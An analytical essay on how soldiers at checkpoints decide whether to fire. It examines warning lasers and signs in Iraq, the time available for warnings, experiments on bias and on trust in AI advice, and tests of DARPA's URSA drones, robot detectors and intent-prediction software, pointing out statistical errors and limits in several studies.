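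Drivers did much better once they knew what to do. When the experimenters paired the lights with signs or spoken commands such as "Stop!", between about 75% and 100% of drivers complied, depending on the combination. The lights made no detectable difference to compliance, so the instructions seem to explain the improvement. More people obeyed a spoken command the second time they heard it, which is a reason for soldiers to repeat a warning before concluding that a driver has refused it.

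In another experiment, the drivers learned beforehand that red meant stop, white meant go right and green meant go left. They missed the laser more often than the ordinary lights. They followed the laser less often in brighter daylight, but everyone followed it when the ambient light was below 14,800 lux, roughly the light of an overcast day.

In *Effects of Lasers on Driving*, Cooke, Mezzacappa and colleagues (2010) tested two green lasers on 38 people from the general public. The drivers had to stop as soon as they saw the laser, and in daylight they did so every time. Their task was easier, which may explain the apparent inconsistency with the earlier result. They had one signal to look for and one response to make, and the laser apparently stayed on until they stopped.

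All 12 drivers in the daytime group complied, but the group is too small to show that nearly all drivers would. Even if 22% of drivers could not see the laser or react to it, all 12 drivers in a group this size would comply about one time in 20. If 22% is the highest plausible failure rate and bombers always ignore the laser, a bomber is at least 4.5 times as likely as a harmless driver to ignore it, compared with at most 1.1 times for a light that nobody has explained. Explaining the laser to the public may therefore help soldiers tell bombers from harmless drivers more than a better laser would.

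The laboratory also tried using lasers to force drivers to slow down, even if they wanted to continue. By day it failed. In the first study, no driver stopped, hesitated or slowed on a winding course after facing the laser or a bright white light, and the laser could not safely be used within 47 metres of a driver. Cooke and colleagues found that lasers slowed people only in near-darkness, below about 5 lux. DVIDS, a US military news service, also reported that the dazzlers already in use worked best at night. But most of the early 2006 incidents in Iraq happened in the daytime, when a laser could signal to a driver but not stop him.

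Mezzacappa and colleagues also fired paintballs at windscreens. Drivers took longer to get through the course when more paintballs hit, though again nobody stopped. The researchers thought that blocking the driver's view was the most promising approach, and the non-lethal weapons programme later sponsored work on using a laser to do it. A driver who can't see may hit something, so this is a way to stop a suspect rather than a harmless first warning.

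None of these experiments included anyone playing an attacker. The likelihood ratio compares how often attackers and harmless people fail to respond, and the experiments measured only the rate for harmless people. The two studies also did not test flares or warning shots.

### The changes in Iraq in 2006

The measures that American commanders introduced in early 2006 dealt with several of these failures. Two types of laser had just arrived in Iraq when Stars and Stripes visited, and Chiarelli said he wanted every gunner to have one if they worked. He preferred the model that fitted on a rifle, because a gunner would not have to reach for a flare or a lamp.

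One brigade commander, Colonel Brian Jones, asked for kits of sawhorses, cones, signs and spike mats that soldiers could place well ahead of and behind their vehicles. The command was making videos to teach soldiers that a car driving erratically might contain a distracted mother and her children. It was also working with Iraq's Interior Ministry on a media campaign to tell drivers how to behave near convoys and checkpoints.

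The track experiments suggest the media campaign may have been the most useful part, at least for the lasers. It was long overdue three years into the war. Cooke and colleagues later advised that lasers could signal to drivers at any hour, but only with "extensive public awareness". Commanders were making several changes at once, so we can't tell from the fall in deaths that year which of them helped.

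It is also unclear how many soldiers followed the new procedures. Global Policy Forum wrote that commanders had adopted many of the improvements human rights groups had suggested, but troops rarely carried them out. The group gave no count, but the military had similar complaints. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis reported that later in the war, the command in Iraq still cited a lack of non-lethal equipment and poor training in its use. The lessons from Iraq did not appear to have reached troops in Afghanistan.

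Money may have been part of the reason. A Brookings commentary arguing for a larger budget put the Pentagon's spending on non-lethal weapons at about $150 million a year, compared with $5 billion for vehicles and other technology to counter roadside bombs. Some of the equipment it called for, such as weapons that disable a car's electronics with radio waves, was still too bulky for infantry, but cones, signs and speed bumps required no new technology.

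### Whether soldiers have time to warn

Many soldiers object that warnings take time they do not have. Whether they are right depends mostly on how far away they first see the car and how fast it is going.

A warning is a fair test only if the driver has time to respond and the soldier has time to see the response. The drivers in the laser study needed at least half a second to react, but they were waiting for the signal. American road designers commonly allow 2.5 seconds for a driver who is not expecting anything. Adding a second for the soldier to notice whether the car is slowing makes 3.5 seconds per warning. If the soldier also keeps four seconds in reserve to decide and shoot, he has time for this many warnings:

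| Distance at which he first sees the car | Car at 55 mph | Car at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 370 metres | 3 (15 seconds in all) | 8 (33 seconds) |
| 140 metres | 0 (under 6 seconds) | 2 (12.5 seconds) |

Root's soldiers have 15 seconds, which is enough time for three proper warnings. Mario Lozano first saw Nicola Calipari's car when it was about 140 metres away. If the car was travelling at 50 mph, as the Americans estimated, he would not have had time for even one proper warning. At 30 mph, he would have had time for one.

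The objection is right about a fast car that appears at close range, where a soldier who rushes through the steps gains little evidence from them. But soldiers can often increase the distance and reduce the speed. Speed bumps that slow traffic from 55 to 25 mph more than double the time available, and they slow even a driver who has missed every sign. Bagwell put this as "distance equals time" and argued that good tactics could prevent most of the difficult decisions about force. When a car gets too close for soldiers to assess it, they often feel they have to treat the driver as a threat.

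Convoys remain the hardest case because a car coming out of a side street may leave soldiers only a few seconds to react, even if they keep larger gaps in traffic or post a vehicle further back.

### What a machine could add

A camera or drone that spotted cars further away would give soldiers more time. For a car travelling at 55 mph, every extra 86 metres at which it is spotted allows one more warning. A machine could also give warnings in the local language, but a recording played over a loudspeaker can do that without AI. Neither helps if the driver has his windows closed and the radio on.

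Confirming that the driver had noticed the warning would be more valuable. Root, whose programme was to use drones and ground robots to question people in this way, suggested to Defense One that a drone might speak to someone and then put a laser spot on the ground to check that he was seeing it. Suppose that nine in ten of the harmless drivers who ignore a warning never noticed it. Among harmless drivers known to have noticed, only about 0.5% would ignore it, and the likelihood ratio would rise from 19 to about 180. Two such warnings, if they were independent, would raise the probability of a bomb from 1 in 100,000 to about 25%, compared with 6% for three unconfirmed warnings.

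A machine may be unable to see a driver's eyes through a windscreen at 300 metres, especially at night, so it might have to rely on cruder signs that he has noticed a warning, such as a brief touch on the brakes. A driver who has noticed the warning may still misunderstand it, or be more afraid of whatever is behind him. Sending more warnings doesn't solve this, because if a driver misunderstands all ten messages, his reactions to the last nine add very little evidence about his intent.

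Root was inconsistent about whether staying in an area shows hostile intent. He said that once people had every opportunity to leave, anyone left "would then have hostile intent". But he also said that someone who stayed outside might have a very good reason, or might be deaf. Software that followed only his first statement would classify a deaf person who stayed as hostile.

The probing can also change how people behave. Root expected anyone with a drone in his face to get angry and perhaps throw a rock at it. He added that angry suspects in interrogations are often innocent and furious at being there. A program that treated anger as a sign of hostility would therefore sometimes be counting a reaction it had caused. Root said that the machines would not act on their own, that they might end up terrorising the population, and that he was not convinced the idea would work.

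His contractors wanted numbers for their software, but there was little data on how people respond to drones. Developers could measure how often harmless drivers ignore a given warning by recording ordinary traffic for a few weeks, but bombers are too rare to measure this way.

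## What controlled experiments show about decisions to shoot, with and without AI advice

Military records describe the people soldiers shot, but seldom the people they considered shooting and spared. In a laboratory, researchers know who is armed, so they can count both false alarms and misses. They can also change one thing at a time, such as a suspect's race or the advice on a screen, to see whether it affects people's ability to tell armed suspects from unarmed ones or only their threshold for firing.

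Participants in these experiments usually have to decide whether someone in plain view is holding a gun, which is easier than working out why a car isn't slowing down.

### Race, fear and expectations

In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Correll, Park and colleagues tested the effect of race with a simple video game. According to the team's University of Colorado web page, *Police Officer's Dilemma*, young men appear one at a time against backgrounds such as parks or city streets. Half are Black and half white, and half of each group hold guns. The player has to shoot the armed men and press a different button for the others.

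In one shooting game, white participants were quicker to shoot an armed man if he was Black, and quicker to decide not to shoot an unarmed man if he was white. When the researchers shortened the time limit, players shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men, and failed to shoot armed white men more often than armed Black men. A lower threshold for shooting Black men would produce both kinds of error. In another team's game, players found it harder to tell guns from harmless objects when Black men held them, so race can also affect how well people distinguish the two.

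The threshold for shooting also depended on what people had just read. Participants who read an article about armed robberies by Black men became readier to shoot Black men, according to Chicago Booth's *Shoot, or Don't Shoot?*, while those who read about white robbers showed no bias. News of a car bomb might similarly lower soldiers' threshold for shooting at cars, though the researchers did not test this.

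The game's scoring favours a fairly low threshold for shooting. Players gain 10 points for shooting an armed man and lose 40 for sparing him, a difference of 50. They gain 5 for sparing an unarmed man and lose 20 for shooting him, a difference of 25. The best strategy is to shoot whenever the chance that the man is armed is above 25 / (25 + 50), or one third.

When police officers and members of the public played the game, only the public set a lower threshold for shooting Black men, though race still affected how quickly the officers decided. James, James and Vila argued in *The Reverse Racism Effect* (2016) that pressing buttons in response to pictures reveals little about behaviour in the field. They put 80 patrol officers in realistic simulators. The officers took longer to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones and were less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed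 white ones.

The officers may have been unusually careful because they knew researchers were watching. Even so, students' biases may not carry over to soldiers. Gregory's claim that ideas about race shaped the shootings in Iraq remains plausible. Unkelbach and colleagues (2008) found that Australian students shot more often at people in Muslim headgear, but those students had none of a soldier's training or experience.

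Fear has a clearer effect. Nieuwenhuys and colleagues (2012) had 36 Dutch police officers face suspects on a screen who suddenly either fired a gun or surrendered. In half the test, a device could fire small plastic bullets back at the officers. With the device on, the officers shot more of the suspects who were surrendering. They still looked at the same parts of the scene, so the researchers concluded that anxious officers acted more on what they expected and less on what they saw.

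Taylor (2020) changed officers' expectations by varying what a dispatcher told them. In a simulator, 306 American officers responded to a call about a possible trespasser, who suddenly produced an object. When the object was a phone, 28% of officers who had been told nothing more shot him, compared with 62% of those told that he seemed to be holding a gun and 6% of those told that he was on the phone.

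The false report lowered the officers' threshold for shooting without changing what they could see. But it was reasonable for them to rely on the dispatcher. For every 100 officers, a true report prevented 22 mistaken shootings and a false one caused 34. So when the man has a phone, reports reduce mistakes overall if they are right more than about 61% of the time. A label from an AI system is the same kind of report, so people should rely on it only as far as its accuracy justifies.

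### Advice from a robot that guessed

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. People with this bias may follow wrong advice, or do nothing because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 students in a laboratory and 423 American adults online in two experiments. Each participant controlled an imaginary armed drone. Eight aerial photographs appeared for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with a tick for enemies and four with a wavy line for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

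A robot then agreed or disagreed. The participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times, after seeing pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. The researchers had programmed the robot to disagree half the time, whether or not the participant was right.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
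| Answers people kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Answers people reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

UC Merced's announcement, *Study* (2024), rounds this to a fall in accuracy from about 70% to about 50%. But accuracy fell only when the robot disagreed. People nearly always kept their answers when it agreed, so accuracy across all trials must have fallen about half as far, to roughly 63% in the laboratory and 53% online.

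The online figure of 41.3% is also hard to reconcile with the others. If people had reversed 67.3% of their answers at random, about 45% would have been correct afterwards. Holbrook and colleagues report that people reversed wrong answers more readily than right ones, which should have raised the result above 45%. Unless the first answers in those trials were unusually accurate, 41.3% looks too low, so the laboratory result is safer to quote.

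Participants had little chance of discovering that the advice was random. The robot's introduction included a warning that it could make mistakes, but nobody told participants whether any answer had been right. Their only clue was how often the robot disagreed with them, which was six times in 12 trials. A robot that was right 95% of the time would disagree with a person who was right 72% of the time in about 30% of trials, or three or four times out of 12. By chance, it would disagree six or more times in about one of every eight sets of 12 trials.

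The online participants rated the robot's skill at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. If they believed the robot was better, it made sense to change their answers, but they were wrong to believe that without evidence.

Participants were also less likely to change "ally" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "ally". Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be more likely to resist bad advice to kill than bad advice to hold back. At a checkpoint, this tendency would give civilians some protection when an AI mistakes them for attackers, but it would make the AI's failures to detect real attackers more dangerous.

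### Labels on a gunner's screen

Australian trainee officers reacted very differently to AI labels. For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (2026), Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested 54 cadets on 21 August 2024 and another 27 that September. Each cadet used a mouse to aim a remote-controlled gun protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. The cadets were to imagine sitting in a shelter 500 metres away, in an area where civilians also carried weapons. Their orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

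Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In half of them, a stranger in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin with a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. In the other half, a man or woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Some clips had labels like those AI vision software puts on objects, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no difference in August, so the researchers darkened and blurred the video for September in case the objects had been too easy to see.

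Again, the labels had no statistically significant effect. In the rifle and camera clips, what the person held mattered far more. The researchers' statistical model gives cadets a 94% chance of deciding correctly about a stranger in military clothing with a wrong label if he held a rifle, but only 32% if he held a camera, which means about two-thirds would have shot a harmless person. Averaged over clothing and labels, the model implies that cadets shot about 71% of the people with cameras in the clearer video and about 86% in the blurred one.

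The cadets were in no danger and had plenty of time. Most were confident in their decisions even when they were wrong, and they were more confident with the blurred video than with the clearer one.

### Hesitant or too ready to fire

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the cadets tended to hesitate before firing. They write that in the clearer video, cadets decided correctly 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire, but only 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. About half the clips showed an armed person, so overall accuracy should have been about 82.5%, but it was 77.6%. The 68.9% figure also contradicts the model's 94% for rifles.

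According to its caption, the chart that gives these percentages divides the results by "participant decision". If so, 68.9% is the share of the cadets' shots that were aimed at an armed person, and 96.1% is the share of their decisions to hold fire that spared a harmless person. The cadets would then have had to fire in about 68% of the clips to produce the overall accuracy, and nearly half of the clips (48%) would have shown an armed person.

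The last two rows of this table follow from that reading.

| | Clearer video | Blurred video |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions that were correct | 77.6% | 69.4% |
| Decisions to shoot that were correct | 68.9% | 62.8% |
| Decisions to hold fire that were correct | 96.1% | 86.0% |
| Harmless people whom cadets shot | 41% | 52% |
| Armed people whom cadets spared | 3% | 8% |

The cadets were therefore much too ready to fire, rather than hesitant. The researchers seem to have confused the share of shots that were correct with the share of armed people whom cadets shot, a mistake that resembles base-rate neglect.

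The paper contains other slips. Its text says that cadets did worse when the stranger was a man instead of a woman, but its table shows that they did better. The researchers also seem to have miscalculated the effect of changing a label, because they added the effect of the new label without fully removing that of the old one. For a man in military clothing with a rifle in the blurred video, they report that replacing a wrong label with a correct one raises accuracy from 87% to 90%, but a consistent calculation from their model gives a fall to 84%. Correcting these errors would not make the labels' effect statistically significant, so the main finding holds.

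But the experiment was too small to show that labels have no effect. In the first round, each combination of camera and label rests on only 54 decisions. The model estimates that cadets given a wrong label spared about 27% of the people with cameras. The true figure with a correct label could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 46%, based on a rough calculation from the published standard errors. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect large enough to save nearly one in five of these people, which would make the labels well worth having.

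The cadets did pay some attention to the labels. In the blurred round, they said a correct label had helped them in 38% of cases and a wrong one had hurt their decision in 45%.

### Why people followed the robot but not the labels

Neither source of advice was worth following, because the robot's answers were random and the Australian researchers' labels were wrong half the time. The cadets were therefore right to give the labels little weight. Neither experiment shows how people would respond to advice that was usually good.

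The most likely reason for the difference is that the cadets could check each label against the object, which stayed on the screen beside it. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after seeing one mistake. In the drone task the symbol had vanished, so people had only a faint memory to compare with the robot's answer. They deferred to the robot more often when they were less sure, which fits this explanation.

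Being able to check a label doesn't help much if people misread what they see. In the clearer video, the cadets said that correct labels had hurt their decisions in 19% of cases. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suspect that the cadets had misread the video. A cadet who mistook the camera for a rifle would think a correct label was wrong, and might then trust the labels less.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues offer another possible explanation: their warning that labels could be wrong may have made the cadets sceptical. But people in the drone experiment had a similar warning and followed the robot anyway, so a warning alone doesn't seem to be enough.

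The robot's humanlike remarks made little difference to how often people changed their answers. In the laboratory it said things such as "I don't agree" and thanked people for changing their minds. Online, participants reversed 67.9% of their answers when the humanlike version disagreed with them, and 65.1% when they saw its verdicts only as text. It may have mattered more that people had to answer, learn that the robot disagreed and then choose again, whereas a silent label was simply part of the picture.

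Sample size explains only part of the difference. The drone experiments produced more than 3,300 disagreements, while the Australian experiment had 972 decisions spread over many combinations of object, clothing and label. It could have missed a modest effect, but it is unlikely to have missed one as large as the robot's.

A checkpoint guard may be able to check a "rifle" label by looking at the object, but he can't check a label of "hostile intent" that way because he can't see the driver's purpose. A guard who receives a judgment about intent is closer to the people in the drone task, and may be as easily swayed.

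### Human and machine advisers compared

The drone experiment had no human adviser, so it can't show whether people trust a machine more than they would trust a colleague. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin made that comparison in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). In May 2025, they tested 236 cadets training to be US Army officers at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

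Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These rates aren't comparable to the much higher ones in the drone experiment, because the trial counts suggest that Kahn and colleagues included trials in which the AI was right or the participant already agreed with it. If about half of the advice was wrong, cadets followed about 8% of the wrong advice and civilians 18%.

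In practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and civilians 52%. If their first answers in the real rounds were about as accurate, the AI's advice led cadets to abandon a correct answer about one time in ten, and civilians about one time in three. Both rates are well below those in the drone experiment, perhaps because these participants could compare the aircraft with a guide.

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials, and treats this as algorithm aversion. But in many of those trials the cadets had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change, so the true rate of aversion could be much lower.

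Cadets changed their answers about equally often for AI and human advisers (6.5% and 6.1%). They sensibly gave more weight to how well the adviser had been tested, switching 8.5% of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6% for one still in testing. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain why they were harder to mislead, but the cadets were also better at the task and took part three years later, when AI was more familiar. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for practice scores and knowledge of AI, though five practice trials measure skill only roughly.

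In a much larger experiment, military personnel trusted AI less than they trusted people. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes a replica of an AI system for choosing targets. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, gives a sample of 2,015 Israeli military personnel across two experiments. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause heavy harm to civilians, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

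Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, though he calls this a single study with clear limitations. The result shows that people didn't favour the machine over a human source, but they could still have trusted both too much. Willingness to approve strikes also measures how much convincing people need, not how well they tell good recommendations from bad ones. People who distrust a system will approve fewer of both. More detail made participants as willing to follow the AI as they were to follow a human officer, but it improves decisions only if it helps them spot the wrong recommendations.

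### The limits of simulations without danger

None of the experiments with AI advice put anyone in danger. The Dutch police experiment suggests that danger lowers the threshold for firing, but the effect of fear on trust in a machine is less clear. A frightened guard might accept advice because he has no time to think, or he might ignore advice that an approaching car is harmless. Holbrook and colleagues suspect that stress would make people trust machines more, but they say their own task was not particularly stressful.

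A mistaken shot also has few consequences in a game. In the Australian experiment it ended the clip, and some cadets complained that the clips were too long. More than 80% of them had played shooting games. These habits and incentives may explain some of the false alarms, so the same cadets might not shoot 41% of harmless people on a real mission.

A cadet could only shoot or hold fire, while a soldier at a checkpoint may also have time to give a warning or ask a colleague what he sees. Someone who would shoot a man with an odd-looking camera if the only alternative were to hold fire might, at a checkpoint, first shout at him to put it down.

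The experiments differ from checkpoints most in how common attackers are. About half the people in the shooting games and the Australian clips were armed. With a firing threshold of 20%, a player who knows this should shoot unless the evidence favours harmlessness by more than four to one. Attackers are rare at checkpoints, so a soldier there should hold fire unless the evidence of an attack is overwhelming. Error rates from these experiments therefore don't carry over to checkpoints.

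The rarity of attacks may also affect how much people trust a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The Australian cadets soon saw incorrect labels, but a guard at a quiet checkpoint might watch a machine correctly pass thousands of harmless cars before the first bomber arrived, and by then he might have stopped checking its results. An experiment to test this would need weeks of uneventful shifts instead of a dozen short trials.

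## How machines that judge threat have performed

How far a guard should trust a machine depends on the machine's task. Detection means noticing that a person or object is there. Classification means identifying it, for example as a rifle or a camera. Inferring intent means working out what someone is about to do. Developers often say that a system finds "threats" when it only detects or classifies.

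### DARPA's drones

The most direct public attempt to make machines infer hostile intent was URSA (Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy), the DARPA programme in which Philip Root wanted drones to question people. Route Fifty's *Surveillance that spots suspicious behavior* (2018) describes the call for proposals. DARPA planned two phases over 36 months and offered up to $22 million for the first. It wanted new algorithms more than new sensors or drones, and it gave bidders an example:

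1. A fixed sensor near an overseas base spots someone crossing a junction towards the base, away from the usual footpaths.
2. A drone plays a warning through a loudspeaker, and the person runs into a building.
3. Someone leaves by a door at the far end. The system recognises the same person and sends another drone.
4. That drone sets off a flash-bang, a device that makes a loud noise and a bright flash, to get the person's attention. Then it gives a sterner warning.
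5. A third drone flies in front of the person and shines a laser dot on him, but he keeps walking in the same way and the same direction.
6. The system alerts a human supervisor and summarises what it saw, what it did and how the person responded.

Most of this is detection and tracking. The inference about intent rests on the person's failure to turn back, and the flash-bang makes it less likely that he hadn't noticed the warnings. But running into a building is weak evidence of intent. In FCW's *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (2019), a fuller version of Root's interview, he suggested that a drone might advise people to go to the nearest building. Someone who followed that advice and then left by the back door to go home would behave just like the suspect in DARPA's example.

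DARPA promises on the programme's web page, *URSA*, that humans will make the final decision on whether to escalate. In Defense One's *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019), Root said he wanted the machines to have more freedom while suspicion was low and humans to take over as it rose. The software would therefore help decide whom to approach and when to tell a soldier about them. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who advised the programme on ethics, told Defense One that he was less comfortable with machines making judgments than with machines presenting facts. In DARPA's example, the summary contains only facts, but the system has already judged that the person deserves a soldier's attention.

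Root, who was not convinced the idea would work, told FCW that the software's numbers would be wrong but would still improve on "the nothing we have now". But soldiers already have their own eyes, road signs and whatever they know about the area. A poor number would help only if soldiers didn't trust it too much.

The results could have settled the question. Four companies shared $22.6 million in DARPA contracts for the first phase, according to FCW, although Kitware, a software company that worked on one of the bids, counts three teams. Root had expected about two teams to continue, but DARPA kept only the one led by Soar Technology, which planned field tests from 2020 to the spring of 2022. Kitware says its part was to detect people on video, recognise them when they reappeared, and identify what they were doing.

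Ravenswood Solutions, another contractor, approved 150 role players to act as hostile or harmless people and to react to the system's probes. Its staff tracked and filmed them and recorded who played which part. Those records could be used to calculate how many hostile actors URSA caught and how many harmless ones it flagged, but neither DARPA nor its contractors seem to have published these figures. This leaves no public evidence that the system worked, though it doesn't mean the system failed, since the military keeps many results to itself.

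Even good results would have been hard to apply to a real street. Scenario writers decided what the actors playing attackers would do, so a program could score well by learning how the writers expected attackers to behave. The actors playing harmless people had agreed to take part and knew that nobody would shoot them, so they had less reason than real residents to run, freeze or get angry.

In October 2020, DARPA was still looking for the basic behavioural science. Martin (2020), in *DARPA to Seek Studies for Simplified Urban Operations*, reported that it would pay $1 million each for studies on helping autonomous vehicles work out who posed a threat in cities. The studies would produce a library of ways for the vehicles to engage with people, which developers would need before they could say how much a given response to a drone should raise suspicion.

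### Finding people at 140 metres

The US Army ran an easier test in July 2022. *DEVCOM ARL FY22 Industry Autonomy Technology Assessment* (Childers, Millemaci and colleagues, 2022) describes how three companies brought four-legged robots with cameras to Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. The robots had to detect and track actors who walked, crouched, carried objects, and got in and out of a vehicle, but they did not have to judge whether anyone was hostile. In one script, a man carries an object to a point on the road, puts it down and walks on. A soldier would wonder whether the object was a bomb, but the trial tested only whether the robot still detected the man.

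The report hides which company was which. Company A's robot struggled at the planned distance of 140 metres, about as far as Mario Lozano was from Nicola Calipari's car when he first saw it. At 70 metres it detected a slow walker but caught a brisk one in only one of four attempts, so the testers moved it to about 40 metres. Even there it consistently detected only one of three actors, a man about 6 feet 2 inches tall. Childers and colleagues suspected that the software had a height threshold. (They print the same results for this robot under both the urban and the woodland tests, so it is unclear how it did among buildings.)

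Company B's system did much better and almost always detected people as soon as they came into view at 140 metres. But it lost one man when he crouched, although no grass hid him, and found him again only after someone zoomed in the camera. Its camera also stopped following a walker and locked onto a door. Company C's robots detected most people at that distance, but their software assumed an average height of six feet and did worse with shorter people.

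These weaknesses would matter at a checkpoint. General Chiarelli wanted gunners to hold fire when they saw passengers, and software that misses short people might not count child passengers. Two of the people American soldiers shot as suspected bombers in Iraq, a farmer and a boy of 12 or 13, had been crouching.

The companies had brought existing products, without Army funding, and the technology has improved since 2022. Getting it to soldiers has taken longer. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (2025) describes soldiers still searching drone video by eye while researchers worked on software to detect targets.

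### How a program can predict "hostile"

In *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026), Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj report that their program predicts the intent of an approaching aircraft with 93% accuracy.

The study used 500 simulated flights for each of eight types of target, including fighters, bombers, missiles, airliners and small drones, because no public recordings of air combat were available. Each flight lasted 20 seconds, and the program made a new prediction every second.

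Three machine-learning models first estimate the type of aircraft from its speed, acceleration, altitude, turning and radar reflection. Alone they are right 74% to 81% of the time, and the combined method reaches 88%. When the combined method can't separate two similar types, it may output both, such as "bomber or airliner", which counts as correct if the aircraft is either.

Next it checks whether the aircraft is making an attacking manoeuvre. This has three conditions:

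- The distance r between the two aircraft is shrinking (dr/dt < 0).
- The other aircraft's nose points towards the defender, within an angle that depends on their positions.
- If the other aircraft is behind, its heading is within 90 degrees of the defender's.

Finally it combines the manoeuvre with a threat level that Bhutia and colleagues assigned to each type in advance:

| | Fighter, bomber or missile | Military helicopter, small drone or unclear type | Civilian aircraft |
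|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking manoeuvre | Hostile | Hostile or suspicious | Suspicious |
| No attacking manoeuvre | Suspicious | Non-hostile | Non-hostile |

The labels in the table don't depend on what the pilot means to do. "Hostile" is the label for certain kinds of aircraft flying towards you, and the 93% measures how often the program uses that label as its designers would. The program's inputs even include the share of each second during which each attack condition held. One box in the table has two labels because an attacking military helicopter fits the written definitions of both "hostile" and "suspicious", and Bhutia and colleagues don't explain how they chose between them.

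In their example, a fighter's label changes from "suspicious" to "hostile" when it turns towards the defender, and back to "suspicious" when it turns away, all within 20 seconds. The pilot's plan may not have changed in that time. A warning that a fighter is pointing at you is useful, but it describes the aircraft's position and movement rather than the pilot's intent.

Bhutia and colleagues argue sensibly that an uncertain answer is safer than a wrong one, but their program then treats uncertainty as a sign of danger. Suppose a model that is right 81% of the time gives an aircraft a 50% chance of being a bomber, 40% of being an airliner and 10% of being something else. The program sets aside 19% for general doubt and scales the rest down, which leaves 40.5% for bomber and 32.4% for airliner. It then works out how far apart those two are:

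α = (40.5 − 32.4) / (40.5 + 32.4) ≈ 0.11

Bomber and airliner each keep only that fraction of their share, and the rest, about 65%, moves to "bomber or airliner". That answer and general doubt both count as a medium threat, so 84% of the program's belief is now in a category that can be rated "hostile" if the aircraft approaches. Only about 4% still supports "airliner". Evidence from the other models and later seconds may settle the question, but until then an airliner looks more dangerous because the program can't recognise it.

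The simulated airliners also fly more slowly than real ones, at 75 to 105 metres per second, while real airliners cruise at about 250. That cruising speed is outside the range the simulation allowed for any civilian aircraft and well inside the range for fighters. The program also uses the radar reflection, which might keep it from mistaking a real airliner for a fighter, but nobody has tested it on real traffic. Bhutia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model deception.

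A checkpoint program built the same way might label a car "hostile" if it matched a wanted model and drove quickly towards soldiers. Its labels could agree with its designers' nearly every time, and it could still label the dark Opel in Kirkuk hostile, even though the driver had his wife and children with him.

### Where the training examples come from

Developers would do better to train a program on people whose intentions were later established, but few such records of real attackers exist. An explosion destroys much of the evidence of how the driver behaved, and few checkpoints had cameras recording the approach. Developers can simulate attackers or hire actors, but then the program learns what its designers expect attackers to do.

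Incident reports contain more examples, but the unit that fired usually decided whether the dead were enemies. Suppose soldiers shot 100 people and recorded them all as hostile, when only 15 were attackers. A program that learned to reproduce the soldiers' labels perfectly would score 100% when tested against those labels but be wrong about 85 people, because it would have learned what alarms soldiers.

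Developers could reasonably label the people soldiers let through as harmless, since most were, but a scout or a bomber on his way to another target would get the same label. Soldiers also learn less about the people they kill than about the people they stop and search. Searching some cars at random and recording the results would give developers labels that don't depend on soldiers' suspicions. Because attackers are so rare, though, these searches would mostly teach the program what harmless drivers look like.

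### General-purpose models looking at pictures

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, were trained on far more material than any military database holds. Researchers have tested some of them on scenes that look dangerous.

*Better Safe Than Sorry?* (2025) tested models on pairs of similar images, one showing an emergency and the other a safe scene. The models recognised 70% to 100% of the emergencies but also called 31% to 96% of the safe scenes dangerous. They had a low threshold for calling a scene dangerous and a limited ability to tell the two kinds apart. The emergencies included accidents and medical crises, so the results are weak evidence of how often the same models would mistake a driver for an attacker. But the pairing is useful, and a checkpoint test could pair a bomber with a lost driver who approaches in the same way.

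An older experiment came closer to judging people. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, “Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police”*, showed videos from home security cameras to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet. About 39% of the videos showed a crime, but the models nearly always answered that no crime was happening or that they couldn't tell. They still recommended calling the police for 20% to 45% of the videos, and the study found a mismatch between these recommendations and whether a crime was happening. A model's answer about what it sees may therefore be a poor guide to what it will recommend.

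Researchers at Princeton Engineering tested 12 models, including GPT 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on recordings from a 185-hour collection of police video. Students had marked when an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help. The best models identified what was happening in a one-minute clip about 77% of the time, and the worst 11%. The models only had to recognise what the officers did, and deciding whether the person facing the officer was a threat would be harder.

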